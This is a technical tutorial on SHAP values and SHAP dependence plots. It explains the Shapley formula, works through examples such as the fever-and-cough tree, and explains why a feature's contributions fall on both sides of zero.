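# SHAP dependence plots: reading feature effects when contributions are both positive and negative

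## What a SHAP value measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of machine-learning models by giving each input a number, the SHAP value, which measures how far that input moves the prediction above or below an average prediction. Lundberg and Lee built the method on a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017). Günther, Szabados and colleagues describe it as one of the most widely used explanation methods in machine learning (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026).

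A SHAP dependence plot is a scatter plot of one input's SHAP value against the value of that input, with one point for each row of a dataset. The points usually lie on both sides of zero. Reading them correctly requires knowing what zero represents and how SHAP calculates each value.

### Predictions and the baseline

A prediction model is a function $f$ that takes a row of data and returns a number. A row may describe a patient, and the number may be that patient's risk of heart disease. The items in the row, such as age or blood pressure, are the model's features. A linear model has one coefficient for each feature, so a reader can see the feature's role in the formula. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no such coefficients. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out, these models perform too many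 operations for a reader to work out a feature's role from the parameters.

SHAP gets around this by comparison. Someone who knows nothing about a patient, and has to guess the model's output, would sensibly guess the average prediction over a group of patients. That average is the baseline. The rows that go into it are the comparison data, which software calls the background data. The actual prediction for the patient usually differs from the baseline, and SHAP shares out the difference among the features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes SHAP values in just these terms, as contributions to the deviation from the global average prediction. With $\phi_0$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the SHAP value of feature $i$, a model with $d$ features satisfies

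$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d .$$

The contributions therefore always add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it is also known as efficiency or completeness. It also means that the signs are relative to the baseline. If the model predicts a risk of 30, the contributions sum to +10 with a baseline of 20, but to −15 with a baseline of 45.

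### The Shapley formula

Additivity alone does not determine each feature's share, since assigning the whole difference to one feature would also satisfy it. SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit changes when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues. In SHAP, the features correspond to the employees and the prediction to the profit. The calculation uses the row's own value for each feature that is present, and treats the value of an absent feature as unknown by averaging over the possibilities.

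There is an equivalent description in terms of order. Reveal the features of a row one at a time, in random order, and record how much the average prediction changes when feature $i$ comes in. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is the mean of that change over all possible orders. As a formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

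Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ runs through every subset that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty set. The quantity $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the row's values are available only for the features in $S$, so $v(\emptyset)$ is the baseline and $v(N)$ is the prediction for the row. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random order.

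SHAP values are additive. When features are added one at a time in any order, the changes in $v$ sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the prediction minus the baseline. Each SHAP value is a feature's average change over all orders, so the SHAP values have the same sum.

Shapley proved that only one rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two features that make the same difference to every group must receive equal shares, and a feature that never makes a difference must receive zero. If one payoff is the sum of two others, its shares must be the sums of their shares, so the SHAP values of a model that sums many trees are the sums of the values for the individual trees. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it does not determine how to average over the features whose values are unknown, and different ways of averaging produce different SHAP values.

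### Fever and cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the calculation with a small decision tree that scores disease risk from two features, fever and cough. A patient with both symptoms has a score of 80, and every other patient has a score of 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the baseline is (80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 20.

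For a patient with both symptoms, adding fever first raises the average prediction from 20 to 40, a change of +20, because half of the patients with fever also have a cough. If cough is added first, fever raises the average from 40 to 80, a change of +40. These are the only two possible orders, so the SHAP value of fever is the mean of the two changes, +30. Cough has the same role in the tree, so its SHAP value is also +30. The two values add up to 60, the difference between the starting average of 20 and the patient's prediction of 80.

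The same arithmetic covers the other three patients:

| Patient | Prediction | Change if fever comes first | Change if fever comes second | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | +20 | +40 | +30 | +30 |
| Fever only | 0 | +20 | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| Cough only | 0 | −20 | −40 | −30 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | −20 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

In each of the last three rows, the two contributions sum to −20, the distance from the baseline down to 0. The model gives the patient with only a fever the lowest possible risk, yet fever contributes +10. This is the mean of two changes: +20 when the fever is learned first, which raises the average from 20 to 40, and 0 when the patient is already known to have no cough. The missing cough contributes −30, which accounts for the low score. Fever contributes +30 for one patient and +10 for another because its effect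 in this tree depends on the cough (an interaction).

To check the split for the first patient against intuition, Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree to 34 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. Most often, participants split the points equally. Some gave more to fever, which comes first in the tree. Fewer gave more to cough, as an older method by Ando Saabas does. That method uses only the order in which the symptoms appear in the tree, so it assigns 20 to fever and 40 to cough. The result modestly supports averaging over orders, since the two symptoms are interchangeable in this tree and an equal split is the obvious answer. The participants did not judge the less obvious +10 for a patient with fever alone.

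With three features the orders no longer weigh every subset equally. A lecture in Interpretable Machine Learning, a course at LMU Munich, works through a model that predicts bike rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. The average prediction is 4,515, and the prediction to be explained is 2,573. For humidity the formula needs four comparisons:

| Features already available | Average without humidity | Average with humidity | Change | Weight |
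|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,515 | 4,635 | +120 | 2/6 |
| Temperature | 3,087 | 3,060 | −27 | 1/6 |
| Wind speed | 4,359 | 4,450 | +91 | 1/6 |
| Temperature and wind speed | 2,623 | 2,573 | −50 | 2/6 |

Humidity comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, so the weights at the top and bottom are larger. The weighted sum is +34. The same figures give −1,653.5 for temperature and −322.5 for wind speed, and the three values add up to −1,942, the difference between the prediction (2,573) and the average (4,515). Humidity's contribution is small and positive even though the prediction is far below average, and it is a weighted mean of two increases and two decreases.

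### Linear models

For a linear model $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ with independent features, the whole calculation shrinks to one line, which Lundberg and Lee derive and Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restate:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$$

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. Each feature has its own term in the sum, so revealing $x_i$ replaces that term's average with its actual value, regardless of the order in which features are revealed. The baseline is the model's output at the average feature values. Lundberg and Lee give it as the intercept $b$, which is correct when the features average zero.

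A second tree from Lundberg and colleagues connects this formula with the fever example by adding 10 points to the first tree's risk score for anyone with a cough. The patient with both symptoms now scores 90, and the baseline rises to 25. Coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, cough has an average of 0.5, so the extra term contributes 10 × (1 − 0.5) = +5. Cough's contribution therefore rises from +30 to +35 while fever's stays at +30, which accounts for the 65 points between 25 and 90. Only half of the extra 10 points counts as a contribution because half of the comparison patients also have a cough, so the baseline already includes the other 5.

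Measuring from the average also keeps an arbitrary choice of coding from changing a feature's contribution. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which being male lowers the output by 10. If contributions are measured from zero, a man's gender contributes −10 when men are coded as 1, but 0 when women are coded as 1. With half the comparison data male, the formula above gives −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 under the first coding and 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5 under the second.

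### Units

A SHAP value has the units of the model's output. In the bike model, +34 means 34 rentals. Many models that predict a yes-or-no outcome work internally with log-odds instead of probabilities, so their SHAP values may be in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, higher probabilities have positive log-odds and lower ones negative. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a model of heart disease. That value would lower the predicted probability by 22 percentage points if it were in units of probability, but would only lower a probability of 50 percent to about 45 percent if it were in log-odds.

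The same contribution in log-odds changes a probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but one of 95 percent only to 98 percent. According to the documentation of the SHAP package, explanations for classifiers from XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular tools for building tree models, are in log-odds by default, while those for random forests from the scikit-learn library are in probabilities. To get a probability from log-odds contributions, a user has to add them all to the baseline and then convert the total.

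Converting the baseline alone from log-odds to a probability gives a misleading figure, because the result is not the average predicted probability. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the log-odds are 0 for half of the cases and 4 for the other half. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88 percent, but the average probability is 74 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.05.

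The choice between log-odds and probability can also change which features look important. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares explanations of one model on both scales and finds that the important features rank differently. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines the difference in a model whose log-odds are a linear function of the features, where a feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone in log-odds but on all the features in probability. Two dependence plots of the same model can therefore have different shapes just because their vertical axes use different units.

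### Averaging over unknown features

The formula does not specify how to compute $v(S)$, the average prediction when some features are unknown. Marginal SHAP values fill in the unknown features with values from the comparison data, regardless of the row's known features. Conditional SHAP values fill them in with values that are likely given the known features, such as a plausible weight for a tall person.

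SHAP values that use the marginal average are also called interventional, and those that use the conditional average are called observational. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and proposed the marginal one as an approximation, since conditional averages are hard to estimate. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree when the features are independent. Fever and cough are independent in the example above, so its figures hold for both versions. With correlated features, the two can differ.

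Exact calculation takes a lot of computation in either case because the number of subsets doubles with every additional feature, passing a million at 20 features. For tree models, a method called Tree SHAP computes exact values quickly. Lundberg and colleagues report that it explains a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds, which makes it practical to compute SHAP values for every row of a large dataset.

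## How a SHAP dependence plot is made and read

The SHAP values for a dataset form a table of the same shape as the data, with a row for each case, a column for each feature and a contribution in each cell. A SHAP dependence plot plots one column of this table against the matching column of the data. Lundberg and colleagues introduced the plot in the same 2018 paper as the fever and cough tree.

### Building the plot

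SHAP's own tutorial, *scatter plot*, uses US census records and a tree model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The code computes SHAP values for 1,000 people and plots one feature, age. Each dot is a person, placed horizontally by age and vertically by the SHAP value of age, in log-odds. The dots rise steeply between the ages of 20 and 40.

Analysts usually plot the most important features first, and the order depends on how they measure importance. In the census model, age has the largest average contribution, ignoring signs, and family relationship comes second. Capital gains come first if analysts rank features by their largest contribution for any single person or by the 95th percentile.

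A pale histogram along the bottom of the plot shows where the data lie. According to the reference page for SHAP's plotting function, a bar containing every row would reach the full height of the plot, so the bars show shares of the data rather than counts. Rows with a missing value have no horizontal position, so the software marks their SHAP values with grey ticks on the vertical axis. For features with only a few possible values, it shifts the dots sideways at random so they don't hide one another, and a dot's position within its column has no meaning. Users can also make the dots transparent, or crop the axes at chosen percentiles to remove outliers. Cropping the vertical axis removes the largest contributions, which may be the main reason to look at the plot for a feature like capital gains.

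Each dot's colour shows the row's value of a second feature. The user can pick this feature or let the software choose the one that appears to interact most strongly with the plotted feature. In the census example the second feature is years of education, and among 20-year-olds the better educated have lower SHAP values for age. The plot shows only the contribution of age, so it does not support the tutorial's conclusion that better-educated 20-year-olds are less likely to earn over 50,000 dollars than those with little schooling. Education makes its own contribution, which may more than make up the difference.

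### Four patients, four dots

The fever and cough tree gives a minimal example. The horizontal axis shows fever, coded 0 for no and 1 for yes, and the vertical axis shows its SHAP value. Red dots are patients who cough, and blue dots are patients who do not. From no fever to fever, the SHAP value rises 60 points for the red dots, from −30 to +30, but only 20 points for the blue dots, from −10 to +10. At each fever value, the red and blue dots are 20 points apart, and this gap is due entirely to cough. With thousands of rows, the same pattern appears as two coloured bands with different slopes, which indicates an interaction between the plotted feature and the feature used for colour.

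### Height, slope and spread

A dot's height is the feature's contribution to one prediction, not the prediction itself, so the dot for the patient with only a fever is at +10 even though that patient's score is 0. A dot at zero means that the feature's value, on balance, neither raises nor lowers that row's prediction relative to the baseline.

One dot may not be typical of its neighbours. In a heart-disease plot from Günther and colleagues, most patients aged about 43 have contributions from age between −0.3 and −0.1, so the example patient's −0.22 is typical. In another model, they examine one patient and the 50 most similar ones, and find both positive and negative contributions even among patients of almost the same age, which an explanation of a single prediction would not have shown.

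The slope shows how the contribution differs between rows with lower and higher values of the feature. These rows represent different people, who may differ in other ways too, so the slope does not show what would happen to one person if the value changed. At a bend, the contribution starts to rise or fall at a different rate. On a plateau, the contribution stays the same as the value increases, but it can still be large. A feature on a plateau at +2 matters more to those predictions than one on a steep stretch near zero. Tree models also produce small steps, because a tree only checks whether a value is above or below a cut-off. A single small jump may only reflect where the training procedure happened to place a cut-off.

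Vertical spread is the variation in SHAP values among rows with the same value of the plotted feature. If the software computes marginal SHAP values exactly, only interactions can cause this spread. Methods that work for any type of model usually estimate SHAP values from random samples, which adds some scatter, as Lundberg and colleagues point out. Correlations between features can also cause spread in conditional SHAP values.

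Where the histogram is low, a few dots determine the apparent shape, and the model had few examples to learn from. A sharp turn at the far right of a plot often comes from a few unusual rows. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises readers to keep their interpretation within the range of the observed data. That range can also have gaps, which the histogram shows.

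### Blood pressure and mortality

The first published dependence plot used data from NHANES I, a US health survey of the early 1970s whose organisers later recorded which participants had died. Lundberg and colleagues kept the 9,932 people with basic blood test results, who were followed for up to 20 years. They trained a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for survival data, using XGBoost decision trees. The model outputs the logarithm of a relative death rate, so a contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the predicted rate and one of −0.7 roughly halves it.

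To choose the settings, they trained on 80 percent of the people and tested on the rest. They settled on 7,000 trees with a maximum depth of 3, each making a very small correction to the sum of the earlier ones. A sum of trees of depth 3 contains no interactions among more than three features (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025, *midr*). After choosing the settings, they trained the final model on all 9,932 people, so the plot shows how the model treats its own training data and does not test whether the pattern would hold in other people.

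The plot has systolic blood pressure on the horizontal axis, its SHAP value on the vertical axis and age as the colour. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Lundberg and colleagues suggest two reasons: high pressure is less surprising in old age, and it may take years to cause fatal complications. The plot does not show which reason is right, or rule out others. It also does not imply that older people with high blood pressure have a lower predicted risk overall. Age was the most important feature in the model, and its own contribution is plotted separately.

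A partial dependence plot, the usual tool at the time, would have shown a single line instead of this vertical spread of points. The colours explain most of the spread, which nearly disappears when the interactions are removed.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using a larger sample from the same survey, with 14,407 people and 79 features. Many of these people had a recorded blood pressure of 180 mmHg, and the contribution of that reading again varied with age. The result held with a different model and sample, but this is not independent evidence because both samples come from one survey. The 2019 paper also has a plot for a model of kidney failure, in which the contribution of blood pressure starts to rise at about 125 mmHg. The spread in that plot seems to come partly from blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Each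 dot is one clinic visit, and the 3,939 patients made 10,745 visits.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

To compute partial dependence for blood pressure, an analyst sets the pressure to 120 in every row, leaves all other features alone and averages the predictions. Repeating this for 121, 122 and so on gives a curve. For feature $j$ and a chosen value $z$,

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z,\, x_{i,-j}),$$

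where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features of row $i$. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the average and drawing one curve for each row. They named the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves.

Their main example shows why the average can mislead. They simulated 1,000 rows with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an outcome of

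$$0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\,\mathbf{1}[x_3 \ge 0]$$

plus noise. The outcome rises with $x_2$ at a slope of 5 when $x_3$ is zero or more, and falls at the same slope when $x_3$ is negative. They then trained a tree model on the data. Its partial dependence curve for $x_2$ was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter, while the ICE curves formed one rising group and one falling group.

A SHAP dependence plot also shows the two groups, but with gentler slopes. If $x_2$ comes first in the order, the average prediction does not change, because the rising and falling cases cancel. If it comes after $x_3$, the prediction changes by $5x_2$ or $-5x_2$. The SHAP value is the mean over the two orders, $2.5x_2$ or $-2.5x_2$, and the other half of the joint effect goes to $x_3$. The dots form an X centred on zero. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright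 and colleagues, 2023) reports the same halving in a neural network trained on a similar function.

The fever tree allows an exact comparison of all three methods:

| Line | No fever | Fever | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curve, patient with a cough | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| ICE curve, patient without a cough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| SHAP values, patients with a cough | −30 | +30 | 60 |
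| SHAP values, patients without a cough | −10 | +10 | 20 |
| Average SHAP value | −20 | +20 | 40 |

The ICE curves and the SHAP values rise by the same amount on average, but not within each group of patients. Fever makes no difference to the score of a patient without a cough, so the ICE curve is flat. The SHAP values for these patients still rise by 20, because half the weight in each value goes to the order in which fever is revealed before cough.

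An ICE curve shows what the model would predict for one row if this feature had another value and the rest stayed the same. A dependence plot has only one dot per row, so it cannot show how that row's result would change with the feature. However, it isolates the feature's contribution, whereas an ICE curve shows the full prediction, so ICE curves start at different heights and can be hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues deal with this by shifting all the curves to meet at one point. Parallel curves then coincide, which indicates an additive effect, and curves that fan out indicate an interaction. In their model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the shifted curves rose in districts with larger homes and fell in those with smaller ones.

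ICE and partial dependence curves usually cover the whole range of a feature for every row, including combinations of feature values that never occur. A SHAP dependence plot has dots only at observed rows, although marginal SHAP values are calculated using predictions for unrealistic combinations, as Herbinger and colleagues note.

### Exact curves for additive models

For one kind of model the dots fall on a single line. Suppose the model is additive, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, and consider marginal SHAP values. As in a linear model, revealing feature $i$ changes only its own term, from the average over the comparison data to the actual value, so

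$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathrm{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

$f_i$ can be a curve of any shape. The dots trace it exactly, shifted up or down by a constant so that its average is zero. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this as part of a more general theorem, and show that it holds for marginal SHAP values however strongly the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP values have this guarantee only when the features are independent.

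They also tried it with Kernel SHAP, which approximates marginal SHAP values for any model. They trained an additive model on census data about commuting and plotted the SHAP values of one feature, a code for the area where a person works, over the model's curve for that feature. The dots lay almost exactly on the curve. This is a single feature in a single model, but it suggests that approximation error need not prevent the result from holding in practice.

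The argument also works for a single feature with a term of its own in a model that has interactions elsewhere. Asashiba and colleagues demonstrate their software on a common test function whose inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1:

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

The term for $x_3$ averages 1.67, so for a model that matched this function perfectly, the dots for $x_3$ would form a thin U, from −1.67 in the middle to +3.33 at both ends. The dots for $x_4$ would form a straight line from −5 to +5. Only the dots for $x_1$ and $x_2$ would spread vertically, because those two features share a term.

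*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares ICE and SHAP plots of $x_1$ for the same function. The ICE curve is almost flat when $x_2$ is small and exactly flat when $x_2 = 0$. Yet the SHAP values of rows with $x_2 = 0$ run from about −2.6 at $x_1 = 0$ to +1.0 near $x_1 = 0.74$, for the same reason as in the fever tree. The paper attributes the difference to SHAP measuring a contribution to individual predictions rather than the overall effect of changing an input.

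The converse also holds. Günther and colleagues point out that if every feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature, the model must be additive, because the SHAP values and the baseline add up to the prediction. The plots support this conclusion only if none of them shows spread.

### A smooth curve through the dots

When the dots do scatter, analysts often draw a curve through them to bring out the trend. Asashiba and colleagues define the curve as the average SHAP value among rows with a given value of the feature:

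$$f_j^{\text{shap}}(z) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[\phi_j(X) \mid X_j = z\bigr].$$

For fever, this average is easy to compute: −20 without fever and +20 with it. For a feature such as income, almost every row has a different value, so the average at that value is just the height of one dot, and the curve has to be estimated using neighbouring dots as well. Herbinger and colleagues fit a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, which minimises the squared vertical distances to the dots. A very flexible curve will follow random variation in the sample, while a stiff one may flatten a real bend or turn a sudden step into a gradual slope. Where data are sparse, both kinds of curve are based on very few dots.

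If the features are independent, this curve for marginal SHAP values is the partial dependence curve minus its average, because the interactions cancel at each value of the feature. That is why the two averages in the fever table rise by the same 40 points. If the features are correlated, the two curves can differ, because partial dependence averages over all rows, while the curve through the dots uses only rows whose actual value is near $z$.

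The curve therefore loses the same information as partial dependence. In the example from Goldstein and colleagues, the X-shaped cloud averages zero everywhere, so a smooth curve would again make $x_2$ look unimportant. The curve is a useful guide when drawn over the dots, but a plot that shows only the curve can hide a strong effect.

Günther and colleagues measure what the curve leaves out as the variance in a feature's SHAP values that remains once the feature's own value is known. If this leftover variance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each of the $d$ features, then adding the average curves to the baseline reproduces the model's output with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. Small leftover variances can add up. With 10 features and a leftover standard deviation of 0.01 each, the guarantee only limits the root mean squared error to 0.1.

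The fever tree's mean squared error equals this limit. Within each column, the dots lie 10 points above and below their average, so the leftover variance is 100 for fever and, by symmetry, 100 for cough. With two features, the limit is 4 × 100 = 400. Adding the average curves to the baseline of 20 gives a score of 60 for the patient with both symptoms, 20 for each patient with one symptom and −20 for the patient with neither. The true scores are 80, 0, 0 and 0, so every score is off by 20 points and the mean squared error is 400.

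## Why one feature's contributions fall on both sides of zero

In the fever tree, the four SHAP values of fever are +30, +10, −30 and −10, which add up to zero. The four values of cough also add up to zero. The same is true for every feature of every model, as long as the rows are the ones that define the baseline. Contributions of both signs are therefore normal, and we can learn very little about a feature from seeing them.

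### Contributions average to zero

A conditional SHAP value is a weighted mean of changes in $v(S)$, the average prediction when the features in $S$ are known. The value of $v(S)$ differs from row to row, but its mean over all rows is always the baseline. In the fever tree, the average prediction is 40 for the half of the patients who have a fever and 0 for the half who do not, and the mean of 40 and 0 is the baseline of 20. Each change in $v$ is thus a difference between two quantities with the same mean:

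$$\mathrm{E}[\phi_i(X)] = \sum_{S} w_S\,\bigl(\mathrm{E}[v(S \cup \{i\})] - \mathrm{E}[v(S)]\bigr) = \sum_S w_S\,(\phi_0 - \phi_0) = 0,$$

where $w_S$ is the weight from the Shapley formula.

A feature's marginal SHAP values have a mean of zero if the features are independent, because they then equal the conditional values. The mean is also zero if the model is additive, even when the features are correlated, because each contribution is $f_i(x_i)$ minus its own average.

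When a model has interactions and its features are correlated, the mean of a marginal $v(S)$ can differ from the baseline, but each feature's contributions still sum to zero over the dataset because a marginal SHAP value is an average of comparisons between two rows. To compare the patient with both symptoms to the patient with neither, the symptoms are switched on one at a time. Switching on fever changes the score by 0 if it comes before cough and by 80 if it comes after, so fever's share is the average, 40. In the opposite direction, its share is −40. Comparing the patient with both symptoms to each of the four patients gives fever shares of 40, 80, 0 and 0, and their mean is the SHAP value of +30. Over the whole dataset, every pair of rows is compared once in each direction, so the shares cancel.

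A feature's SHAP values average exactly zero only if the software computes them exactly and the plotted rows are the comparison data. Analysts often use a small sample as comparison data and explain other rows. The average is then close to zero if the two sets of rows are similar.

*REPID* (2022) describes functional ANOVA, which splits a prediction function into a constant, a function of each single feature, and joint functions for combinations of features. Each of these functions averages zero over the data. Enouen and Liu (2025) explain in *INSTASHAP* that a feature's SHAP value is its own function plus an equal share of every joint function that involves it. Because these parts all average zero, the feature's SHAP values also average zero.

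If a feature's contributions average zero but are not all zero, some must be positive and others negative. With marginal SHAP values, a feature that the model never uses contributes zero in every row.

One-sided contributions arise when the Shapley formula divides up something other than a prediction. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) applies the formula to a model's mean squared error. With no features known, the error is the variance of the outcome. Features that help predict the outcome reduce this error, so their average contributions are negative.

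The positive and negative contributions must sum to zero, but there can be more of one than the other. Suppose an additive model adds 10 points for a condition that 1 percent of patients have. The contribution is 10 × (1 − 0.01) = +9.9 for those patients and 10 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.1 for the other 99 percent. If 99 percent had the condition, the contribution would be +0.1 for patients with it and −9.9 for the rest. The large contributions would change from positive to negative even though the model is the same.

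In the mortality model trained on the US health survey, Lundberg and colleagues observe that blood pressure has a large contribution only for a minority of people with high pressure, and that several features have long tails of positive contributions but none of negative ones. They conclude that extreme measurements can greatly raise the risk of death but cannot greatly lower it. This conclusion correctly describes predictions relative to this population's average, but it partly reflects which values are rare. The baseline already includes common healthy values, so they can only have small negative contributions.

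### A straight line and a parabola

If a model predicts $2x$, and $x$ is equally often 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in the comparison data, then the average of $x$ is 5, the baseline is 10, and the contribution of $x$ is $2(x-5)$. A row with $x = 3$ has a prediction of 6 and a contribution of −4. Raising $x$ to 4 raises the prediction to 8 and the contribution to −2. A higher $x$ always gives a higher prediction, even where the contribution is negative. The contribution at $x = 3$ is negative only because 3 is below the average of $x$.

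The heart-disease plot from Günther and colleagues has a similar pattern. The contribution of age is negative for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. The negative value is relative to the ages in the comparison data, so it does not mean that age protects the younger patient.

Now let the model predict $x^2$, with $x$ equally often −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The baseline is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2, and the contribution is $x^2 - 2$:

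| $x$ | Prediction | Contribution | Change in prediction if $x$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | +2 | −3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | +3 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 | +5 (outside the data) |

Raising $x$ from −2 to −1 lowers the prediction from 4 to 1, even though the contribution at $x = -2$ is positive. The contribution at $x = 1$ is negative, but raising $x$ to 2 raises the prediction from 1 to 4. The five rows also include positive contributions where the prediction rises with $x$ and negative ones where it falls, so readers cannot infer from the sign of a contribution which way the prediction would move if $x$ increased.

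### Sign, slope and size

A contribution's sign, its size and the slope of the plot are separate properties, and none of them determines the others.

Enouen and Liu describe a SHAP value as the height of a curve rather than its slope. In one of their examples, the model is $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The contribution of $x_1$ is $\cos(2\pi x_1)$. At $x_1 = 1/4$ the contribution is zero, but the curve is steepest there, with a slope of about −6.3. At $x_1 = 0$ the contribution reaches its maximum of +1, and the slope is zero. Someone who ranked features by their contributions to a single row with $x_1 = 1/4$ would therefore dismiss $x_1$, even though a small change in it has the greatest effect there.

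Bordt and von Luxburg likewise point out that SHAP values are unrelated to the gradient, because they do not depend on how the model behaves near the row. For example, adding $5\sin(\pi x)$ to the parabola $x^2$ changes none of the five predictions, because the sine is zero at whole numbers, so all five contributions stay the same. But the slope at $x = -2$ goes from −4 to about +11.7.

In an additive model, the slope of the dependence plot matches the slope of the prediction because the dots trace the feature's own curve. Interactions can make the two slopes differ. Günther and colleagues show a plot that rises with age even though the patient's predicted risk falls.

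A feature's SHAP value can also be near zero for a row whose prediction it influences. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that this can happen when the changes in $v$ for different subsets cancel. The increases and decreases for humidity in the bike-rental model partly cancel in the same way.

### Three causes of mixed contributions

The plots for $2x$ and $x^2$ both show positive and negative contributions, but for different reasons. For $2x$, the dots form a line that crosses zero once, with negative contributions on the left and positive ones on the right. Any steadily rising curve gives this pattern, and a steadily falling one reverses the signs. For $x^2$, the dots form a U that crosses zero twice, so the contributions are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. In both plots, rows with the same value of $x$ have the same contribution.

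An interaction can give a feature's contributions opposite signs in rows where the feature has the same value, which spreads the dots vertically on both sides of the zero line. In the X-shaped plot of Goldstein and colleagues' simulated data, the dots at $x_2 = 0.8$ are at +2 or −2, depending on $x_3$.

Dots at the same feature value can spread vertically and still share a sign. Fever contributes +30 or +10 for patients who have it and −30 or −10 for those who do not, so the interaction with cough changes the size of the contribution but not its sign. Where a curve crosses zero, even a slight spread produces both signs, but the difference between dots at +0.01 and −0.01 is negligible. An interaction that reverses a feature's effect produces dots well above and well below zero at the same feature value.

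In an additive model, a feature's contribution crosses zero where the feature's term equals its average over the comparison data. The model need not change there, so the crossing is not necessarily a threshold. If the term is $2x$, the crossing is at the average of $x$, but if the term is nonlinear, it can be elsewhere. For example, if $x$ is equally often 0, 1 and 2, the average of $x$ is 1 and the average of $x^2$ is 5/3, so the contribution of $x^2$ crosses zero at about $x = 1.29$.

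Every feature whose contributions vary has both positive and negative ones, so mixed signs cannot distinguish strong features from weak ones. In the $2x$ model, $x$ has contributions of both signs, yet it is the only feature and accounts for every difference between predictions. Readers sometimes take mixed signs to mean that a feature is weak because they assume the values cancel out. The values do cancel in the average over the dataset, but each prediction has only one contribution from the feature.

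A model can produce mixed contributions without contradicting itself. The model that predicts $x^2$ applies the same rule to every row, and that rule gives high predictions at both extremes. Even the opposite signs at $x_2 = 0.8$ follow from a consistent rule that involves $x_3$.

Contributions can fall on both sides of zero without any noise. Sampling error may add scatter, and a model may have learned random patterns in its training data. An exact calculation for a fixed model gives the same SHAP values every time. To check for sampling error, an analyst can repeat the calculation with a different random seed and see whether the dots move.

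### Summaries in a single number

Software and research papers often reduce a feature's contributions to one number. The rows below show what the common summaries capture in four cases: the straight line, the parabola, the condition that 1 percent of patients have, and the interaction in the simulated data of Goldstein and colleagues.

| Contributions | Average | Rows above zero | Average absolute value | Correlation with the feature's value |
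|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2(x-5)$ | 0 | 40% | 2.4 | 1 |
| $x^2-2$ | 0 | 40% | 1.6 | 0 |
| +9.9 or −0.1 | 0 | 1% | 0.2 | 1 |
| $2.5x_2$ or $-2.5x_2$ | 0 | 50% | 1.25 | 0 |

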